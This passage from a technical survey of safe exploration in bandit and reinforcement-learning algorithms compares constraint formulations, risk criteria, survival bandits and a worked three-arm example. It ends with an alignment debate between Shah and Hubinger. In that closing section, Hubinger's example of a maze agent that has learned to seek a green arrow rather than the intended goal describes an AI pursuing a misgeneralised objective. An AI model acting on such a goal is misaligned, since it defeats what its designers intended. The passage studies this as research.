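The first term comes from an action with a high reward and a cost close to the cap. In one world, its cost equals the cap. In another, its cost is higher by about $1/\sqrt{T}$, a difference too small to detect reliably in $T$ episodes. To be safe in both worlds, the learner must sometimes choose a less rewarding policy whose cost is at most $\rho$ below the cap. It must do this in a fraction of about $1/(\rho\sqrt{T})$ of the episodes.

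With $\rho = 0.1$ and a million episodes, the possible excess is 0.001, so the learner must choose the safer policy in about 1% of episodes. If it loses one unit of reward each time, it loses 10,000 units over the run, which is $\sqrt{T}/\rho$.

The second term comes from the need to find a policy with a larger margin. For example, two untried actions may both have high rewards, but one has a margin of $\rho$ and the other is unsafe, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If the unsafe action exceeds the cap by about $\rho$, a learner with a starting margin of $d$ can try the two actions in only a fraction of about $d/\rho$ of its episodes. Telling them apart takes about $1/\rho^2$ trials.

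If $d$ is 0.01 and $\rho$ is again 0.1, the learner needs about 100 trials but can explore in only one episode in ten. Learning therefore takes about $1/(d\rho)$, or 1,000, episodes, and the learner uses its low-reward starting policy in most of them. Pacchiano and colleagues' earlier lower bound, in which the slack is squared, applies when the starting policy has the largest possible margin.

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, matches the lower bound in $T$, $d$ and $\rho$, up to logarithmic factors. It first searches for a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$. While searching, it chooses at random between the starting policy and a candidate policy, with probabilities set so that the cap holds even if the candidate is as costly as the data allow. Once it finds a policy with enough margin, it uses that policy as its new baseline and starts optimizing for reward.

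With the figures above, the two terms add up to about 11,000. An algorithm that kept the original baseline would have a bound of order $\sqrt{T}/d$, or 100,000. The improvement comes entirely from finding the safer policy first, and it would disappear if $d$ already equalled $\rho$.

These figures leave out the size of the problem. The lower bound uses a problem with three actions and one step per episode, but the guarantee for MA-OPS also grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, each of the guarantee's two terms is more than 10 million, even ignoring constants, and 10 million is the most any learner could lose over a million episodes.

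The guarantee also requires the starting policy. Zuo and Stradi describe a 2025 algorithm that begins without one and learns a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, but it breaks the cap while learning. The bound on its total excess is of order $1/\rho^4$, or about 10,000 for $\rho = 0.1$.

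## Risk-averse learning

Risk-averse learning changes the learner's objective, whereas a cap on cost limits how the learner may pursue reward. The learner scores each arm by both its average outcome and how bad its outcomes can be, then looks for the arm with the best score. No threshold rules out any arm, so the learner still plays the best-scoring one even if every arm is dangerous.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the field into methods that change the criterion for a good policy and methods that change how the learner explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Risk-averse objectives belong to the first branch, along with worst-case objectives and caps on total cost. SafeOpt and learners that consult a mentor belong to the second. A learner from the first branch may still take dangerous actions while searching for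 the arm its criterion favors.

### Scoring a steady arm and a gamble

Suppose a steady arm always gives a reward of 0.3, and a gamble gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The gamble has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25.

The oldest criterion here is mean-variance, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 for choosing investments. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) defines an arm's score as $\sigma^2 - \rho\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\rho$ the user's tolerance for risk. Lower scores are better. With $\rho = 1$, the steady arm scores −0.30 and the gamble −0.25, so the steady arm is better. The gamble is better once $\rho$ exceeds 1.25.

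Value at risk looks at one point of the distribution. At level $\alpha$, it is the smallest reward $y$ such that the arm pays $y$ or less with probability at least $\alpha$. Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, give a formula that also works for arms with only a few possible rewards:

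$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha} F(y)\,dy ,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability of a reward of at most $y$. For the gamble at 50%, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0. At 80%, the worst outcomes include some ones and their average is 0.375, which beats the steady arm. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, conditional value at risk approaches the worst-case criterion, which is the lowest reward an arm can pay.

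| Criterion | Steady arm | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | gamble |
| Mean minus variance | 0.30 | 0.25 | steady arm |
| Value at risk, 50% | 0.30 | 0 | steady arm |
| Conditional value at risk, 50% | 0.30 | 0 | steady arm |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0 | steady arm |
| Floor of 0.40 on the mean | forbidden | permitted | gamble |

The arm that all four risk criteria select violates the floor. The floor constrains only the mean, while a risk-averse learner accepts a lower mean to avoid the worst outcomes. A certain 0.3 may well be better than an even chance of nothing if the reward is one patient's health, but the mean matters more if the reward is a day's revenue, because good days can make up for bad ones.

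The ranking also depends on the period over which someone bears the risk, as Sani and colleagues note. Over 100 rounds, the steady arm yields a total reward of exactly 30, while the gamble yields about 50 and averages about 40 in the worst 5% of runs. Conditional value at risk at 5% therefore ranks the steady arm higher for a single round but the gamble higher for the 100-round total.

Each criterion leaves out different information about the outcomes. Suppose one drug improves a patient's condition by 10 points in 98% of cases and kills the patient in the other 2%, with death scored as −100. A second drug always gives an improvement of 6 points. The first drug has the higher mean, 7.8. It also has the higher value at risk at the 5% level, 10, because deaths make up less than 5% of outcomes. Its conditional value at risk at the same level is −34, so only that criterion selects the second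 drug.

The mean-variance criterion can reject an arm for its good outcomes, because they increase its variance. With $\rho$ below 0.5, an arm whose reward is always 0 scores better than the gamble, although the gamble's reward is never below 0. Conditional value at risk avoids this fault but adds little to the mean when outcomes are yes or no. At the 25% level, the hospital's original treatments A, B and C all score 0, because the worst-off quarter of patients on each treatment fail to recover. At higher levels, it ranks the treatments by recovery rate, as the mean does.

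*Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) interprets the mean-variance objective as a Lagrangian, with the weight on variance acting as the multiplier on a constraint. But in the bandit, the user fixes this weight in advance rather than adjusting it until the variance meets a cap.

### What regret measures

In an ordinary bandit, each pull of a given arm adds a fixed amount to regret. Sani and colleagues instead calculate regret by scoring the learner's whole sequence of rewards on its variance and mean, then subtracting the score the best arm would have received over the same number of rounds.

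Switching between arms can then add to regret even if each arm always pays the same amount. Suppose one arm always pays 0 and another always pays 1. A learner that alternates between them receives the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, which have a variance of 0.25. Sani and colleagues call this extra variance "exploration risk".

Their first algorithm, MV-LCB, resembles UCB1. It plays the arm with the most favourable plausible score, which for mean-variance is the lowest confidence bound. If one arm clearly has the best score, the algorithm's regret per round shrinks roughly like $\log^2 n / n$ over $n$ rounds. But if two arms tie, it keeps switching between them, and the regret per round stays near a quarter of the squared difference in their means. The steady arm and the gamble tie at $\rho = 1.25$, where the regret would stay near 0.01 per round however many rounds are played.

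The second algorithm, ExpExp, plays all $K$ arms equally often for $K(n/14)^{2/3}$ rounds and then stays with the arm that has the best score. Its expected regret per round is at most $2K/n^{1/3}$ for any arms. But with $\rho = 1$, always playing the gamble instead of the steady arm adds only 0.05 regret per round, and the bound for two arms falls below 0.05 only after 512,000 rounds.

Low regret in this sense does not guarantee a safe trial. Sani and colleagues describe a learner that picks one of the two constant arms at random and plays it throughout. Its record has no variance, so it has no regret under pure variance minimisation, but half the time it earns nothing. A hospital that will run only one trial has reason to worry about this risk, which the variance within a single record does not capture.

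In *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014) choose arms by risk but analyse regret in terms of mean reward. Their MIN algorithm always plays the arm whose lowest reward so far is highest. They prove that its regret grows logarithmically, assuming that the arm with the best minimum also has the best mean. This assumption fails for the steady arm and the gamble. If MIN settles on the steady arm, it loses 0.2 of mean reward in every round.

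The proof also assumes that low rewards are common enough for the learner to see them. If an arm's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest reward observed in about 60 pulls is within 0.05 of the true minimum with 95% probability, whereas estimating a mean that closely took 738 patients in the hospital example. But if the worst outcome is a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance on each pull, the learner has a 37% chance of not seeing it in the first 1,000 pulls.

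Galichet and colleagues' other algorithm, MARAB, pessimistically subtracts a margin for uncertainty from its estimate of each arm's conditional value at risk. In tests on 1,000 artificial problems with 20 arms, it had moderately higher regret than a well-tuned upper-confidence algorithm. In two representative problems, its worst rewards were better than ExpExp's at low and medium risk levels, because ExpExp has to try every arm equally at the start. In a simulation of battery management, MARAB had slightly more regret than the upper-confidence algorithm and somewhat better low rewards.

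Cassel and colleagues cover many criteria at once by scoring the full distribution of the rewards received. They compare the learner with an oracle that knows every arm's distribution and may switch arms as rewards come in. The oracle's best choice can depend on the rewards it has already received. Suppose there are two rounds and the score is the lower of the two rewards. If the oracle got 0.3 from the steady arm in the first round, it should play that arm again, but if it got 1 from the gamble, it should repeat the gamble, because the expected minimum is then 0.5, compared with 0.3 if it switches to the steady arm.

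Under conditional value at risk and most other common criteria, always playing the best single arm does as well in the long run as any other policy. Cassel and colleagues' algorithm, U-UCB, therefore estimates each arm's score, adds a bonus for uncertainty and plays the arm with the highest total. Its regret per round is at most of order $\sqrt{K^2\log(KT)/T}$, or $K^2\log(KT)/T$ if the score changes smoothly with the distribution. For two arms and a million rounds, these bounds are about 0.008 and 0.00006, ignoring constants.

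The smoothness condition can fail for simple arms. After an odd number of pulls, the gamble's observed value at risk at 50% is 0 if most of the rewards were 0, and otherwise 1. Both results are equally likely however many pulls the learner makes, so the estimate never converges. The estimate of the gamble's conditional value at risk does converge, but only the slower rate applies.

### Spread and ignorance

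The learner faces two kinds of uncertainty when it pulls the gamble. The reward is randomly 0 or 1, however well the learner knows the arm. The learner is also uncertain about the arm's mean reward, but this uncertainty shrinks as it collects data and the confidence bounds narrow.

Avoiding variable rewards and avoiding unfamiliar arms can lead to different choices. When a familiar arm's rewards vary widely and an untried arm's may be steady, a learner that avoids variability would have reason to try the new arm, while one that avoids the unfamiliar would stay with the arm it knows.

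Mean-variance and conditional value at risk measure spread. The learner needs an arm's rewards to estimate them, so it has to play arms whose risk it doesn't know. The two-worlds argument also applies here, because before the first pull an untried arm looks the same whether its rewards are steady or disastrous. For the hospital's three original treatments and 1,000 patients, ExpExp would give each treatment, including the unsafe C, to about 17 people. The problem is worse at low risk levels, because conditional value at risk at 5%, for example, uses only the worst five results from every 100 pulls.

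MARAB explores less because of its pessimism. Between two arms with the same observed score, it plays the one it has tried more often. But Galichet and colleagues acknowledge that if an arm does badly in its first few pulls, MARAB may never return to it. The algorithm therefore protects against repeated harm but may abandon a good arm, and it does not make the first pull of each arm any safer.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the learner sensitive to risk that comes from its own lack of knowledge. In its grid-world experiment, the learner doesn't know how its actions move it, but becomes less uncertain as it observes more moves. Risk-seeking learners explored more and had higher regret. Risk-averse and risk-neutral learners behaved almost identically, with only a minor difference in the number of falls, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that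 this kind of risk aversion prevents accidents.

Both kinds of caution appear in work from 2026. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* and the infra-Bayesian learner in the trap bandit are cautious because of ignorance. Dragazis and Pacchiano address spread by capping realised cost, which is a constraint rather than an objective.

### When losses end the run

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, keep the reward objective unchanged but stop play if the learner's budget falls to zero or less. The learner starts with a budget $B$ and adds each reward, which may be negative, to it. Riou and colleagues suggest that an ethics committee could set $B$ before a drug trial. For an investor, $B$ is the money available at the start.

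Unlike the conservative bandit's credit, the budget depends on the rewards the learner actually receives, and the learner has no baseline arm for building it up safely. Good rewards can replenish the budget, whereas in the usual knapsack bandit every pull uses some of it.

When rewards are −1, 0 or 1, the arm most likely to survive has the highest ratio of gain probability to loss probability, while the arm with the highest mean has the greatest difference between the two. Suppose a cautious arm gains 1 with probability 0.10 and loses 1 with probability 0.01, and a bold arm does so with probabilities 0.60 and 0.30. If the learner plays only one arm, the chance of ruin is the ratio of its loss probability to its gain probability, raised to the power $B$. The table is for $B = 3$, 1,000 rounds and a learner that knows both arms.

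| Strategy | Chance of ruin | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious arm only | 0.1% | 90 |
| Bold arm only | 12.5% | 263 |
| Cautious arm until the budget reaches 10, then bold arm | 0.2% | 283 |

A real learner must find out which arm is which while it has only 3 units to lose. An ordinary bandit algorithm explores early and makes up the losses later, but here early exploration can end the run. Riou and colleagues therefore recommend first playing whichever arm seems to be working, exploring once the budget is comfortably large, and then settling on the arm with the highest mean.

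They prove that no policy is best for every problem. Suppose one of two arms is good and the other bad, and the learner can't tell them apart. Starting with the first arm gives a better chance of survival than starting with the second if the first is good, and a worse chance if it is bad. A ruined learner earns no further reward, so the difference in expected reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In an ordinary bandit, the reward lost to a bad start becomes negligible over a long run.

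Riou and colleagues look instead for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one for which no other policy does at least as well on every problem and better on some. Their algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, has this property when rewards are −1, 0 or 1. For other rewards between −1 and 1, they extend their results on the chance of ruin but describe obstacles to extending the Pareto-optimality result. Pareto-optimality is also a modest aim, because it doesn't by itself guarantee a high chance of survival on any particular problem.

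A learner that always plays the arm with the highest average reward cannot exhaust its budget if some arm never gives a negative reward and the budget exceeds the number of other arms. It plays each of those other arms only while that arm's total reward is at least 0, so it can lose at most 1 on each. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which arm is safe.

In the survival bandit, ruin is a loss only because it ends the stream of rewards. This makes sense for an investor, but when an ethics committee stops a trial to protect patients, the harm has already happened. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) lets the user set how strongly the learner avoids ruin, separately from ruin's effect on reward, and allows any reward distribution.

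### Unintended risk aversion

A learner can also become risk-averse without being given a risk criterion. The epsilon-greedy algorithm plays a random arm with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) considers one arm that always gives a reward of 0 and another that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The means are equal, so a risk-neutral learner would eventually play each arm half the time. The paper proves that epsilon-greedy plays the constant arm with probability approaching 1.

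The cause is uneven sampling. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner plays the variable arm in 95% of rounds while its average is above 0, but in only 5% while its average is below 0. New data soon pull the average back down after a lucky streak, but they arrive 19 times more slowly after an unlucky one, so the average stays too low for much longer.

The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring, and that one of the best arms gives a constant reward. In simulations without a constant arm, the learner was still risk-averse, though less extremely. Haupt and Narayanan also found that the effect can persist for a long time when the variable arm has the higher mean. In their example, the variable arm's rewards lay between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1, and the constant arm's reward was 0.

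They propose two corrections. The first divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that arm, so rewards from arms it was unlikely to choose count for more. This works for two arms if the learner explores enough. Dividing by the probability itself, rather than its square root, removes the bias in the estimated means but makes the learner risk-seeking. The second correction adds a bonus for rarely played arms, as UCB1 does, and works for any number of arms.

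This accidental caution does not replace a safety rule. The learner still tries every arm, and it avoids the variable one because of a false estimate that it rarely checks. The caution can also be unfair. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a lender using such an algorithm could turn away applicants from groups with more variable credit records, even if they are as likely to repay as other applicants.

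*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) may contain another example. It trained five neural-network agents on many two-armed bandits, with settings from risk-averse to risk-seeking. The agents' choices mostly shifted in the intended direction, but the agent meant to be risk-neutral appeared slightly risk-averse. A small bias in a single agent is weak evidence, and this bias could have a different cause from the one in epsilon-greedy.

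## The formulations compared on one problem

Suppose a learner has three arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and a floor of 0.4. It knows that one arm, the known-safe arm, has a mean of 0.5. It knows nothing about the other two, a good arm with a mean of 0.8 and a bad arm with a mean of 0.1. Pulling one arm gives no information about the others. Each pull of the known-safe arm adds 0.3 to regret, and each pull of the bad arm adds 0.7.

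### Three ways to spend the same slack

If every arm the learner pulls must meet the floor, it can never leave the known-safe arm, by the two-worlds argument. It commits no violations but loses 300 over 1,000 rounds.

If the floor applies to a lottery's expected reward, the learner can draw an untried arm with probability $q$. That arm might be worth nothing, so the expected reward could be as low as $0.5(1-q)$, which meets the floor of 0.4 as long as $q$ is at most 0.2.

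Four pulls of the known-safe arm earn 2.0. If the floor applies to the running total, this is the minimum for five rounds, so the fifth pull can go to an untried arm.

Both of these rules give a fifth of the early rounds to untried arms. Suppose the learner divides those rounds equally between the two, and the observed averages match the true means. By the simple Hoeffding formula, the good arm's lower bound reaches 0.4 after 12 pulls. That takes about 120 rounds, including 12 pulls of the bad arm and 96 of the known-safe arm, and costs about 37 in regret. After that, the learner can play the good arm all the time. (With the wider radius that holds in every round, the good arm would need 87 pulls, which at the starting rate would use up 870 of the 1,000 rounds.)

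Only the limit on the total would let the learner save up its risky pulls, for example by playing the known-safe arm 96 times and then untried arms 24 times in a row.

If the arms could be blended, as SEGE requires, the largest safe weight on an untried arm would again be 0.2. The learner could then explore without ever going below the floor. But a blend includes only a fifth of the untried arm's effect, so the same precision takes 25 times as many pulls, or about 290 for each untried arm instead of 12. Testing both arms this way adds about 180 to the regret.

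All three methods depend on the slack. If the floor rises to 0.45, the share of pulls that go to untried arms halves, the good arm needs 16 pulls to qualify, and regret under the lottery or total rule rises from 37 to 98. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) ran a small simulation with four arms and also found that regret grew as they lowered the cap towards the cost of the known-safe arm.

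### Rules that do not use the slack

Doubly optimistic play lets the learner try any arm that might be safe. On this problem, it is the same as ordinary optimistic play. The known-safe arm's upper bound on reward is always at least 0.5, so the highest upper bound is too, and the safety check never excludes the arm that has it. The penalty also makes no difference, because a pull of the bad arm falls 0.3 short of the floor but 0.7 short of the best arm, and only the larger shortfall counts.

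The main term in Chen and colleagues' bound allows about 6 pulls of the bad arm in 1,000 rounds and 12 in a million, for a regret of about 4 and 8. These numbers are small because the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 is wide. Their other bound, which holds for any gaps, limits regret to about 830 for three arms and 1,000 rounds, which is more than the 700 from always playing the bad arm.

Risk criteria need the full distribution of rewards. If each reward is 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25 for the known-safe arm, 0.16 for the good arm and 0.09 for the bad arm. Mean-variance selects the good arm if the user's risk tolerance is above 0.1. Below 0.1, it selects the bad arm, whose rewards vary little because it usually fails. Khezeli and Bitar make the related criticism that risk-sensitive algorithms tend to make total reward less volatile but don't explicitly limit the risk in each round.

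### Adding a mentor or a similarity assumption

A mentor can solve this problem with one answer, because the situation is the same in every round. If the mentor plays the good arm, the learner copies it, with no violations and no regret. If the mentor plays the known-safe arm, the learner still loses 300. If the mentor mistakenly plays the bad arm, a learner with no other feedback will repeat the mistake 1,000 times.

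A similarity assumption helps only if there are more arms. Suppose the arms lie on a line and the mean changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. The known-safe arm has a slack of 0.1, so any arm within one unit of it must also be safe. But the good arm's mean is 0.3 higher than the known-safe arm's, so the good arm must be at least three units away.

An arm in between can connect them. An arm one unit away with a mean of 0.6 has slack of 0.2. If the learner knew that slack exactly, it could certify arms up to two units further on, including the good arm. The learner would never certify the bad arm as long as the limit on how fast the mean changes is correct.

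### Assumptions and guarantees

In the table, "tail" means that the rule concerns bad individual outcomes as well as the average. Most guarantees hold only with high probability.

| Model | What is hidden | What the learner knows at the start | What the rule constrains | What it guarantees | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended arms (SEGE) | reward vector | a safe arm with slack, a bound on the vector's length | arm | expected reward above the floor in every round | interactions between ingredients, a bound that is too low |
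| Lotteries | mean rewards and costs | a safe arm with slack | lottery | mean cost within the cap before every draw | a "safe" arm that is unsafe, costs that change |
| Similar arms (SafeOpt) | reward function | safe starting points, limits on how the function varies | arm | every tested point safe | a sudden drop, a badly chosen kernel |
| Doubly optimistic play | mean rewards and risks | the cap | arm, through a penalty | few unsafe pulls relative to a long run | risks that change, results that arrive late |
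| Discarding unsafe arms | damage rates | the cap and a margin | arm | a finite expected number of pulls of each unsafe arm | damage that nobody records |
| Conservative bandits | rewards of the alternatives | a baseline arm | total | running total close to the baseline's | a baseline that gets worse |
| Constrained decision processes | rewards, costs, effects of actions | usually the cap | total | often only that the final policy meets the cap | poor cost estimates |
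| Capped individual cost | how each patient responds | effect of dose, size of the noise | tail | each patient's cost probably within the cap | noise larger than assumed |
| Risk criteria | reward distributions | the criterion | no constraint; the tail affects the score | low regret on the chosen score | disasters too rare to appear in the data |
| Bayesian guardrail | true theory of harm | a prior that includes it | arm | estimated risk at least as high as the true risk | a true theory that is missing or dropped |
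| Abstention | rewards on unfamiliar inputs | one input where acting pays, a limit on how rewards vary | arm, by distance | slowly growing regret | inputs that drift away, harm from doing nothing |
| Asking a mentor | payoffs of actions | a mentor, similar situations | total risk | nearly as safe as the mentor | a mentor who makes mistakes |
| Testing first | risks of policies | where failures are likely | arm chosen for real use | an arm close to the best score | failures nobody expected, tests that cause harm |

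### Which guarantees imply which

An algorithm that is safe in every round is also safe in total, but it can be safe in total without being safe in every round. Similarly, a lottery over arms meets the floor on average if every arm in it does, but it can also meet the floor on average while giving a 20% chance to an arm worth nothing.

If the per-round risks of violation in Khezeli and Bitar's model add up to at most $\delta$, the cumulative constraint holds throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their argument shows only that the per-round constraint implies the cumulative one, although they describe the cumulative constraint as a special case of the per-round one.

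Choosing arms at random complicates these implications. Suppose a learner plays an arm worth exactly 0.4 with probability 0.95 and otherwise plays an arm worth nothing. It meets a per-round safety requirement that allows a 5% risk, but the mean reward of its random choice is only 0.38. A learner whose random choices all have a mean reward of 0.4 meets the cumulative constraint on average, but an unlucky first draw can immediately put its total below the floor.

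As with Zuo and He's measure, gains in some rounds can offset violations in others. A learner that alternated between the good and bad arms would have no net violation, but its shortfalls alone would add up to 150 over 1,000 rounds. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) gives one algorithm that bounds violations without letting gains offset them, and another that meets the limit in every episode.

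When the safety constraint is a floor on reward, low regret limits violations. On this problem, each pull below the floor adds more than 0.4 to regret, so a learner with a regret of 40 has made fewer than 100 such pulls. Low regret no longer limits violations when harm is measured separately from reward, as the liver-damage example showed.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven types of constraint. One of their results implies that if a learner averages at most 0.05 bad pulls per run, it has at most a 5% chance of making any in a given run. The converse is false, since a learner that has a 5% chance of playing the bad arm in all 1,000 rounds, and otherwise never plays it, averages 50 bad pulls per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable cumulative constraint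 can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to rewrite a limit on total cost as a limit on the cost of each step. The learner subtracts the cost so far from the total limit and uses the remainder as the limit for the next step. If the total limit is 3 and the first two steps have costs of 1 and 0.5, the next step may have a cost of up to 1.5. But if no step can have a cost above 1, this limit rules out nothing at the start. The rewritten constraint is mathematically equivalent to the original, so it adds no protection.

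Some researchers consider per-step constraints easier to handle than cumulative ones, in theory and in practice. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls per-step constraints significantly harder, because the policy must stay safe at every step regardless of chance. The three-arm problem gives some support to both views. The strict per-step rule is easy to follow because the learner only has to keep playing the known-safe arm, but the learner can then never learn about the other arms.

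Algorithms with different types of constraint also tend to be safe at different stages. In Wachi and colleagues' table, seven of the eight algorithms for a fixed per-step limit guarantee safety during training. Of the algorithms that learn by acting and limit expected total cost, only one does. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts from a safe policy trained on existing data or in simulation. Under its assumptions, SOOPER meets its constraints with high probability throughout learning. The starting policy has the same role as a known-safe arm, so the guarantee depends on that policy also being safe in the real environment.

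### What counts as safe exploration

After OpenAI released Safety Gym, the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger debated the goal of this kind of research. They used Shah's distinction between two kinds of exploration. In across-episode exploration, a training algorithm tries different behaviour in different attempts at a task to find out what earns reward. In within-episode exploration, the trained model gathers information that helps it during the current attempt. For example, OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota, learned to check how much health a particular monster had in each game.

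Hubinger doubts that avoiding "accidental mistakes" is a useful definition of safe exploration, because it's unclear whose view decides what counts as an accident. To an engineer, any unintended failure is an accident, so the definition would cover most of AI safety. If an accident is something the model itself didn't intend, avoiding accidents just means being competent. If it is anything that earns a low score in training, every failure to generalise counts. He proposes defining safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration, for example by reducing the reward lost to it.

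He also regards constraints as another way of writing part of the objective. On this view, a cap on cost mainly helps specify what the designers want, and it contributes to safe exploration only insofar as it also limits what the algorithm tries during training.

He worries more about exploration that a model has learned to do for itself. With random exploration, engineers can check whether the actions are safe on average in a given environment. They are on the three-arm problem, where a random pull earns 0.467 on average, which is above the floor. Shah objects that this is not what researchers usually mean by safe, since random actions can still lead into a trap. Here, one random pull in three would go to the bad arm.

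Learned exploration may also serve the wrong goal. Hubinger gives the example of a model that has learned to look for a green arrow in a maze when its designers wanted it to reach the end. Exploring a larger maze would make the model better at finding the arrow, but it would have no reason to try both the arrow and the end to find out which one the designers meant.

Shah's main argument is that in machine learning, safe exploration already means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident, so using the same name for a different problem causes confusion. He agrees that this definition does not make sense for powerful AI systems, because it takes the view of an engineer outside the system. But it makes good sense for current systems. For example, engineers want to train a self-driving car without a single collision, and they can use their own knowledge to guide its training.

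Shah also questions whether Hubinger's definition is really different. He asked for a case where improving across-episode exploration would differ from preventing accidental mistakes, but Hubinger gave none because he thought "accidental mistake" was too unclear. Shah thinks a model should learn about its goal the same way it learns about anything else, by estimating how useful the information would be. Hubinger replies that nobody knows how to build such a model, how to verify that it works this way, or which possible goals it should consider.

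The bandit models mostly address the problem as Shah describes it. They define a violation from outside, by an arm's true mean, and a known-safe arm is a form of engineer's knowledge. In these models, a constraint can also do more than describe the objective. On the three-arm problem, the best choice is always the good arm, whether the floor applies to the arm, the lottery or the total. But the loss over 1,000 rounds is 300 under the strict rule and about 37 under the other two, entirely because the rules differ in what they let the learner do while learning. Hubinger's description fits better when a cap on a separate cost permanently rules out the most rewarding arm.

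Another participant in the discussion suggested treating safe exploration as ordinary low-regret learning, since a learner can't have low regret if catastrophes dominate the total. This works for a reward floor, but it shares the weakness of Liaw and Plaut's model, in which any fixed loss looks minor over a long enough run. A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym expected no sharp line between accidents and acceptable behaviour. A robot arm can crash into a table, but it can also slowly wear itself out by the way it moves. Chen and colleagues' penalty, which grows with the size of the excess, fits this view.

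A few models come closer to Hubinger's question because the learner is unsure what people consider harmful. SPOT estimates an unknown safety threshold, Li and colleagues infer costs from people's judgements, and Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses several theories of harm. Hubinger saw DeepMind's work on hypothetical behaviours mainly as a way to restrain exploration. A commenter pointed out that one of its four methods selects the behaviours whose reward is most uncertain for people to evaluate, so it also explores what people want. But in that method, as in the bandit models, people wrote the rule that decides what to find out next, whereas Hubinger is concerned with a model that makes that decision itself.
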